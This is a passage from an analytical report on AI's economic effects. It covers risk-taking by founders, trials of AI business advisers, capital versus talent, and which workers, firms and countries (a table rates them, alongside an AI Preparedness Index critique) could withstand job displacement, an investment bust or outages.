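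Most players are ruined because they stake too much each time. If they risked only a third of their money each time, they would typically end with about $1,380 and 62% would end ahead, though even the luckiest would have less than $18,000. An investor can do better by backing many players at once. A fund that gave all 1,024 players their $1,000 and kept the proceeds would turn about $1 million into $6.3 million. Investors can therefore sincerely urge founders to take risks that most of those founders will regret. But the fund's result depends on the bets failing independently, and in an AI investment bust many would fail together.

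Real start-ups follow a similar pattern. The economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied two decades of American founders backed by venture capital. The founders received an average of $5.8 million for their stakes, but almost three-quarters of them received nothing.

AI could help risk-takers by reducing how much they lose when they fail. A founder who has spent a week on a bad idea loses much less than one who has spent nine months. If each lost bet in the example took 20% of the player's money instead of 60%, the typical player would end with about $10,500. This is the best argument for Segato's side. But smaller losses also attract more competitors, so success may become rarer. A player who won only two of the ten bets would end with about $670, even with the smaller losses.

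### Do bold people use AI more?

Cautious people seem warier of AI. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports research in which women's greater general aversion to risk helped explain why they saw AI as riskier than men did. *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024) found that people would give up almost 20% of the median wage for an occupation with a ten-percentage-point lower risk of automation. Risk-tolerant people would give up less, so they may end up in better-paid jobs that AI is more likely to take. They would lose that advantage if the jobs disappeared.

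There is less evidence on actual use. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) hypothesises that risk-tolerant programmers are more inclined to use AI tools, based on how people have approached other new technology. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews twelve papers on personality and AI, with mixed results. Extraverts tended to find AI easy to use but didn't consistently think better of it, and conscientious people seemed to recognise its usefulness without necessarily using it more. None of this shows that any personality type earns more from AI.

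Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations and found that those who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than the others even before it came out. Many workers thought it could make them more productive, but their employers restricted its use or they felt they needed training first. This gives some support to the claim that workers lose out by waiting for permission. However, an employee who ignored a ban and pasted confidential files into a chatbot could lose their job.

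Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of the firms had already invested in AI. Many of the smaller firms were only starting to, although they should be able to act fastest because they have fewer managers to convince. Large companies can act abruptly. The payments company Block laid off nearly half its employees in early 2026, and Sun reports that its shares jumped 25% in after-hours trading. The jump reflects investors' hopes, since nobody yet knew how well the smaller company would run.

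### What trials with business owners found

Randomised trials are better evidence on profit because bold people can't select themselves into the group that gets help. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. Half could ask it business questions over WhatsApp, and the rest got a training guide. On average, the adviser made almost no difference to sales or profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while the weaker half lost 8% in the first analysis and nearly 10% in a later account, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

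The weaker and stronger halves of the owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements, which cost them more than the new customers brought in. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

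The trial counts against the advice to "just do things", because the weaker owners acted on the AI's suggestions and would have been better off ignoring them. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which is far less capable than today's models, so the harm might be smaller now. Owners would still have to judge which suggestions suit their own shop and its location.

A trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups had a happier result. All of them received AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, found that this group discovered 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. It also wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more staff. One start-up went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue within the ten-week programme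 without hiring any technical staff, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical firm gained. For example, if nine start-ups earn $10,000 each and one earns $100,000, total revenue would rise 1.9-fold if the largest grew to $271,000, even if the other nine gained nothing. The real gains were probably more evenly spread than this, since the firms that studied the cases were also 18% more likely to win paying customers.

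This trial is good evidence that small firms can grow quickly with AI and little outside money. It is weaker evidence that boldness helps, because the researchers changed what the firms knew, not how much risk they took. Founders in the other group had the same tools and had presumably also been bold enough to start a company, but they earned less.

### Starting a firm is not the same as profiting from it

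More people seem to be starting small firms with AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares areas of China with more and less AI expertise before and after ChatGPT's release. The areas with more expertise each gained about eight extra small firms per quarter, but fewer large firms opened there. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a survey in which 47% of people who founded a business in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes research on nearly 95,000 American start-ups, in which generative AI helped firms raise money and reach important milestones with fewer workers.

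None of these figures measures what the founders earned. Suppose a city's businesses spend $1 million a year on web design, split equally among ten firms. Each firm takes in $100,000, spends $60,000 and makes a profit of $40,000. If AI cuts the cost of running a firm to $20,000, each could make $80,000, but that profit attracts new firms. Once fifty firms share the same $1 million, each takes in $20,000 and makes no profit. There are then five times as many firms, but the whole benefit has gone to customers, who get far more work for the same money.

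Some founders may also have started firms because they had no better option. If a designer loses a job and registers a one-person business, that business counts as a new firm even if it earns half the designer's old salary.

### If money can buy talent

Using AI heavily already costs money. In *Escape the Permanent Underclass*, Taylor (2026) reports paying $200 a month for an AI coding tool and describes a former Wall Street analyst who spends $4,600 a month running twenty-two sessions at once. Rudolf Laine, co-author of the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, argues in an essay later adapted for the series that once AI can do nearly all paid work, capital, meaning both money and things like factories and data centres, would matter more than ever, and talent and initiative would matter less.

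Laine's argument starts from the difficulty of buying talent today. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, yet SpaceX, founded two years later, has been far more successful. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, and the most talented may care more about their own project than about a salary. AI would remove both obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies of a proven AI researcher, all working on whatever the owner wanted. A venture fund might stop looking for founders and use AI systems to run hundreds of start-ups directly.

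Suppose it costs $1,000 to have AI try out a business idea, and one attempt in 1,000 becomes a great success. A founder with $10,000 can make ten attempts and has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. An investor with $10 million can make 10,000 attempts and should expect ten successes. If the founder had good enough judgement to double the odds of each attempt, the founder's chance would still be only 2%. The founder would need judgement that made each attempt about 67 times as likely to succeed to have an even chance. A few founders may have judgement that good today, but they would lose their advantage if investors could buy equally good judgement from an AI company.

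One reader of the essay denied that SpaceX had ever had less money than Blue Origin. Another pointed to Google, which invented the design behind today's language models and had more cash, chips and data than its rivals, yet fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's case shows that a rich company can waste its lead, but it is weak evidence that initiative beats capital, because both rivals also raised many billions of dollars.

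Others objected that "capital" covers assets that would fare very differently. Inflation could destroy the value of cash, while a nuclear power station that supplied data centres might become more valuable. One reader expected wealth to shift towards whatever remained scarce once AI had made labour cheap. These are good reasons to doubt that today's rich would remain the richest, but they mostly imply that wealth would pass to other owners. Initiative gets more support from the objection that customers may prefer a business run by someone they know, such as a neighbour's taxi app.

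The most radical objection is that ownership might not survive. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises the belief that people will one day trade their AI shares for moons and galaxies. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that neither property nor shares would save anyone, including billionaires. If so, both saving money and getting rich from a start-up would be futile.

### Disorder first, ownership later

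Laine also thinks that AI has made it easier to start a company for now, and urges readers to do something ambitious while they can. Segato and Laine could both be right, but about different periods. While AI is changing quickly, nobody knows which products will sell or how courts will apply old laws to them, and people who experiment find out first. Once AI can run a company as well as a founder, and legal disputes over ownership are settled, income would depend mainly on what people own. Something similar happened in Russia, where enterprise mattered most at first and political ties mattered more later. Stinnes's empire, which grew because of inflation, did not last long after the inflation ended.

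People who take the initiative gain from disorder only up to a point. In a recession, a founder may find cheap offices, good staff looking for work and weakened rivals. But the founder also needs customers with money, a working payment system and courts that enforce contracts. In a failed state like the one in Hammond's timeline, a local militia might take a new firm's profits.

Acting first can also mean choosing badly. The Digital Data Design Institute article warns that a company that commits to one AI supplier too early may find itself locked into the wrong one within a year.

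Kadadi fears that nobody will be able to build a software company once a future model can do all software work. But that model would also destroy many of the software companies that people had hurried to build before it arrived. Suppose someone leaves a $90,000 job and builds a firm that pays them $150,000 a year until the model comes out three years later. They would be $180,000 better off than if they had stayed, which is a good result but not enough to support a family for life. Selling the firm before the model came out would bring in more, unless the buyers also expected the model.

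### Getting rich and being useful

Agency can bring private rewards without producing much for anyone else. The essayist Sam Kriss visited young founders in San Francisco for Harper's, and Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'* reprints long extracts from the essay. Kriss concluded that being highly agentic had less to do with doing things than with "constantly chasing attention online". One subject had baited OpenAI's Sam Altman into buying him a gaming computer, and other people then sent gifts because they didn't want to miss the trend. Kriss was writing satire, which favours strange cases, so the essay can't show how common they are.

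A decision can also harm the person who makes it but help others. When the weaker Kenyan owners cut their prices, their profits fell but their customers paid less.

In the betting example, whether society gains depends on where the winnings come from. If they come from new medicines or better software, total wealth rises sixfold, even though most players end up poorer. If they come from software that buys up concert tickets and resells them to fans at a higher price, the winners have mostly taken money from other people.

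Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that the fear of missing out is a poor reason to chase wealth. If the next few years are the last in which people can get rich by their own efforts, they are also the last in which people can change the world, and it would be a waste to spend them building business software to avoid the underclass. Alexander expects ordinary people to be fine even if a few oligarchs own nearly everything, because some of the oligarchs will be generous. Everyone else would then be comfortable but dependent on the oligarchs' goodwill.

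A society that wants more people to take useful risks can make failure easier to survive. American founders can usually lose a company without losing their house, because the law limits shareholders' liability to what they invested, and bankruptcy courts let people with debts they can't repay start again. Some of the enthusiasm for agency may be a response to a society that no longer offers people much help, a view from an essay by James Vincent that Belshaw discusses in *The valorization of “agency” is also an adaptation*. But people with no savings or safety net can least afford to lose 60% of what they have.

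## Which people, firms and countries could best withstand each kind of shock?

To withstand a shock, a person has to keep paying for food, housing and other necessities, a firm has to avoid bankruptcy, and a country has to keep payments, tax collection and law enforcement going. A household with a year's savings and no debts could get through most of the upheavals described so far, though it wouldn't grow rich from any of them. Hugo Stinnes gained more than almost anyone from Germany's inflation, but his companies did not survive its end.

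The table rates some typical cases by this standard. "Good" means small losses, "fair" means heavy losses but a likely recovery, and "poor" means the person, firm or country might not recover. A long outage lasts a month or more. In the rows for countries, "state failure" means that other states fail. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Mass displacement | Investment bust | Fiscal crisis | State failure | Long outage |
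|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk with few savings | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Professional with AI shares | Good, may profit | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Electrician with no debts | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Owner of computing capacity | Good, may profit | Poor if in debt | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Established firm with plenty of cash | Good | Good, may profit | Good | Fair | Fair |
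| Indebted software company | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| New small firm | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Taiwan or South Korea | Good, may profit | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| India | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| New Zealand | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |

### Which workers could adapt to losing a job

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The index gives equal weight to savings that people can spend quickly, skills that other occupations also need, the number of jobs nearby, and age.

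There is some evidence for each of the four. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, partly because they had savings. Savings seem to help people search for longer more than they help them find better-paid work, since severance worth two months' earnings lengthened job searches but didn't noticeably raise the next wage. Workers who moved to a job that demanded more skill caught up with their old earnings path within seven years, while those who moved to a less skilled job never did. In Sweden, people in thinly populated areas lost more income than people in cities. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

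About 37.1 million Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI, those where it could help with the most tasks. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the midpoint for adaptability, such as marketing management and web design. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptability, including general office clerks, who score 22 out of 100, and secretaries, who score 14. According to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, about 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women, and the group is most common in college towns and state capitals. Its size is uncertain, as Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million in another version of the study covering 300 occupations.

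The index is better suited to the loss of one job than to the loss of many similar jobs at once, as Manning and colleagues acknowledge. A web designer's skills would also suit web development or software testing, but those jobs are also among the most exposed to AI. If AI took over all three, the designer's transferable skills would be worth much less. Evidence on education is mixed. In one American study, graduates who lost their jobs took a 20% pay cut, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school, because the graduates lost more of the value of what they had learned at their old firm.

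A fiscal crisis would hurt some of the same clerks. The least adaptable occupations include court clerks, tax examiners and the staff who decide who can claim public benefits. A government short of money might dismiss them just when unemployed people needed their help. An investment bust would hurt clerks less because it would probably slow automation, though they could still lose their jobs in a recession.

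Electricians are much less exposed to AI and score well for adaptability. But if office workers lost their jobs, electricians' customers would have less to spend, and some of those workers might retrain as electricians. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research in which wages rise at first as AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as displaced people crowd into physical work. Electricians building data centres would also lose that work in a bust. During a long outage or after a state failed, people would still need repairs and could pay in cash or goods.

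### How owning shares changes the result

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, studied the jobs and wealth of more than 28,000 British workers. About 60% of those near the top of the income scale were in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% of those near the bottom. But the best-paid tenth had the most wealth, held the largest proportion of it in assets such as company shares, and depended least on wages.

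In one model, AI lowers the wages of high earners and raises those of low earners, yet the highest earners still end up with more income because their investments return more. Wage inequality falls slightly, while wealth inequality rises considerably. Because workers in the model can lose tasks and pay but not their jobs, it probably understates the harm to a professional with a large mortgage.

High earners also include many people who own few shares. ESRI's *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* projects that job losses will fall most heavily on higher-income households, while the extra returns on capital will go to those at the very top. A well-paid couple with a new house and no investments could therefore lose from AI while the owners of the firms they work for gain.

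Suppose a designer earns $97,000, the median for highly exposed American jobs in Morgan Stanley's analysis, and owns $200,000 of AI shares. If AI takes the job but the shares rise by 50%, the $100,000 gain would cover almost three years of the pay lost by moving to a $60,000 job. If a bust instead cut the shares by 60%, the designer would lose $120,000 but might keep the job. A secretary with $5,000 of the same shares would gain only $2,500 from the 50% rise, less than a month's pay.

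This protection can fail if AI companies compete away their profits, because the designer could then lose the job without gaining on the shares. Someone who works for an AI company and owns its shares could lose both income and savings in a bust.

Morgan Stanley's economists think affluent Americans "may be safer than advertised", largely because of the shares they own (Fortune, 2026). But part of that wealth comes from the AI boom. Oxford Economics estimated in January that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7%, with most of the gain going to high earners (Fortune, 2026). A crash could wipe out much of affluent Americans' share wealth before any of them lost a job.

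The designer's shares would be of little use if the state failed, because their value depends on courts and police to enforce ownership. In a long outage, the designer would still own the shares but might be unable to sell them or access a bank account.

### Debt, cash and size in firms

Debt can turn a modest fall in sales into bankruptcy. Suppose a software company takes in $100 million a year, spends $70 million on running the business and owes $250 million at 9% interest. After paying $22.5 million in interest, it has $7.5 million left. If customers use AI to bargain its prices down by 10%, it has only $20 million to cover the $22.5 million in interest. A rival with the same revenue and running costs but no debt would still make $20 million after the same price cut.

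The indebted company could also fail in an AI bust, even if it kept its customers. If its loan fell due and nervous lenders wanted 13% to refinance it, the interest would be $32.5 million a year, more than the company earns. The bust would reduce competition from AI, but perhaps too late to save the company.

Unlike software companies, owners of computing capacity benefit when AI spreads quickly. Their machines are busy, and they profit as long as the price of computing holds up. In a bust, their survival would depend mainly on how much they had borrowed. They would also be an obvious target for new taxes in a fiscal crisis, and they would fare badly in a failed state because a data centre can't move and needs a working power grid.

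An established firm with plenty of cash, such as a supermarket chain, could withstand most of the shocks. People still buy food in a slump, and the chain could use AI to cut its own costs. In a bust it could buy weaker rivals and pay less for computing. If the state failed, it could hire guards, as companies do in Hammond's timeline, but that wouldn't give its customers an income. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that complicated AI regulation may also favour dominant companies that can absorb the cost of compliance.

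New small firms as a group may gain from rapid change even as many individual ones close. In the IMF exercise, the benefits go mainly to new entrants and firms that use AI heavily, while existing workers and borrowers bear most of the costs. A two-person firm has few wages or rents to pay, so it can shrink quickly when sales fall, but it has few reserves if sales stop altogether. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found in 2016 that the typical American small business had enough cash to cover 27 days of spending. A five-week outage would ruin many such firms unless landlords and suppliers agreed to wait for payment. The founders might still recover if they had kept their own savings separate from the business.

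### What the AI Preparedness Index measures

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* rates 174 countries from 0 to 1, using data up to 2023. It averages four scores, for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and trade, and regulation. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77 and India 0.49, according to IndiaAI. Advanced economies average 0.68 and emerging ones 0.46, while South Korea scores 0.73 and the Philippines 0.50, according to The Khmer Today's *IMF*.

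The index measures readiness to adopt AI, not the ability to withstand its consequences. Social protection, the share of people covered by benefit schemes, is one of eleven indicators in one of the four scores. A country that went from the worst coverage in the world to the best would therefore raise its overall score by only about 0.02. Lending to private borrowers counts for nearly twice as much, and more lending raises the score, although heavy private debt would make a bust worse. The index leaves out public debt. The IMF itself advises against using the index to rank countries, partly because it relies on perception surveys.

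Digital infrastructure can also make a country more vulnerable to an outage. In September 2025, a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon took hundreds of South Korean government services offline, some for weeks. It also destroyed a store of officials' files that had no external backup. The government kept working, but one that relied less on digital systems would have lost fewer services.

### Taiwan and South Korea compared with India

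Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems use. If AI replaced office workers everywhere, Taiwan and South Korea would lose jobs too, but their governments could tax the profits of domestic chip makers. Chip makers might do well even if competition eliminated AI companies' profits, since those companies would still need chips.

An AI bust would hurt both Taiwan and South Korea badly. When the internet boom ended, Taiwan's exports fell by about 17% in 2001 and its economy shrank, although it was growing again the next year. South Korea may have further to fall this time because AI has pushed its exports so high.

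India's technology and outsourcing industry employs between five and six million people and earns more than $200 billion a year by selling office work abroad. If India lost half of those sales to AI, it would lose around 2.5% of its GDP and much of the foreign currency it uses to buy oil. The industry employs only about 1% of Indian workers, so most people would feel the loss indirectly, through fewer customers and less tax revenue. The Philippines has almost the same preparedness score as India, but outsourcing employs a larger share of its workers, roughly 4%.

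An AI bust would do less direct damage to India than to South Korea or Taiwan, because India exports few chips. But India has less room to borrow, because its public debt is about 80% of GDP, compared with roughly half of GDP in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan. If interest rates rose by two percentage points, India would eventually pay an extra 1.6% of GDP a year in interest, South Korea 1% and Taiwan 0.5%.

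Taiwan's and South Korea's greatest weakness is energy, since they import more than nine-tenths of what they use. If war or the collapse of trading partners stopped fuel shipments, chip factories would have to close and homes would lose power. India also imports most of its oil, but it mines a lot of coal and grows most of its own food. Many Indians still use cash, which would help them keep buying goods if an outage stopped electronic payments.

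Barhoumi and colleagues expect rich countries to gain most from AI but also to face stronger political resistance, because more of their workers are in jobs exposed to AI. A rich country such as South Korea could therefore have the money to help displaced workers but have trouble agreeing on how to spend it.

### Which countries could manage if others failed

In *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*, King and Jones (2021) looked for countries that could keep a complex society running through a worldwide collapse from causes such as climate change, pandemics and resource shortages. A "node of persisting complexity" is a place that would keep a significant part of today's technology and organisation, such as a working power grid.

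King and Jones began with the twenty countries that ranked best in an index of vulnerability to climate change and readiness to adapt to it. They then gave each country up to five points for farmland per person, up to five for distance from large populations that might migrate there, and up to five for its own energy and manufacturing. Five countries scored more than 10 in total. They divided each of these scores by the country's climate rank to get a final rating.

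| | Climate rank | Score out of 15 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 2 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Ireland | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Iceland | 9 | 11 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

New Zealand's large lead comes mostly from the formula, which divides each country's score by its climate rank. Australia has the same score, but its final rating is less than a sixth of New Zealand's because it ranks thirteenth for climate instead of second. Dividing by rank exaggerates small differences near the top. Norway scored 9 and ranked first for climate, so it would have rated 9.0, well ahead of New Zealand, if it had passed the first test. King and Jones call their own analysis "simple and superficial".

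Their criteria are still useful. New Zealand can feed itself and gets most of its electricity from hydro, geothermal and wind power. But it makes few machines, imports its liquid fuel, and depends on foreign companies for most of its software and AI, weaknesses that matter more in an AI-driven crisis. Its isolation would keep large migrations away but make spare parts harder to get. South Korea scored only 6, despite its huge manufacturing industry, because it has little farmland and lies close to large populations.

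A country that does well on this list can still be vulnerable to another kind of shock. Ireland has plenty of farmland, but American technology companies pay much of its corporate tax, so an AI bust could cause a budget shortfall.

### What people can prepare for on their own

Private preparation works best against an outage. The Dutch central bank advises people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days. The Swedish government asks households to be able to manage without help for a week. If most people did this, emergency services could concentrate on those who couldn't.

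People disagree about how to prepare for longer upheavals. Some who expect AI to surpass humans soon advise investing as much as possible, because shares might become vastly more valuable. Others advise people in their thirties or younger to spend their money now rather than save it for after 2050, because most goods may become much cheaper and governments may redistribute wealth. An emergency fund makes sense on either view, because it also helps with an ordinary layoff.

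Saving to buy shares in an automated economy would help only under fairly narrow conditions. Power would have to be concentrated enough that people without shares got almost nothing, but not so concentrated that the largest owners could take small investors' shares. If democracy survived, voters could demand a share for everyone, including people who hadn't saved. Without democracy, a portfolio of a few hundred thousand dollars would be poor protection against someone with a private army or control of the police.

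Savings also lose value when many people need them at once. A family that loses its income can sell its house and move somewhere cheaper, but if a third of the families in town try this together, they may find no buyers at a price that covers their mortgages. Stored food can get a household through a month without shops, but not through years without police or a harvest.

### What helps in most shocks

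Low debt helps in nearly every column of the table. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that spending and employment fell more in American counties where households had borrowed heavily before the 2007–2009 crisis. The main exception is very high inflation like Germany's in 1923, which AI seems unlikely to cause.

Income from several unrelated sources also helps, but a second earner may not provide it. Rockall and colleagues found that if one partner in a British household had a job exposed to AI, the other often did too. A lawyer married to an accountant is less safe than one married to a nurse, because the couple could lose both incomes to similar software. Variety helps towns as well. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which job-seekers had better opportunities in cities with a wider mix of industries.

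Strong local institutions are harder to measure, but they can replace part of a national system. When a strike closed most of Ireland's banks from May to November 1970, people kept paying one another with cheques that no bank could clear, and the economy went on functioning. The economist Antoin Murphy attributed this largely to pubs and small shops, whose owners knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques to accept. An online shop would have much less information for making that judgment.
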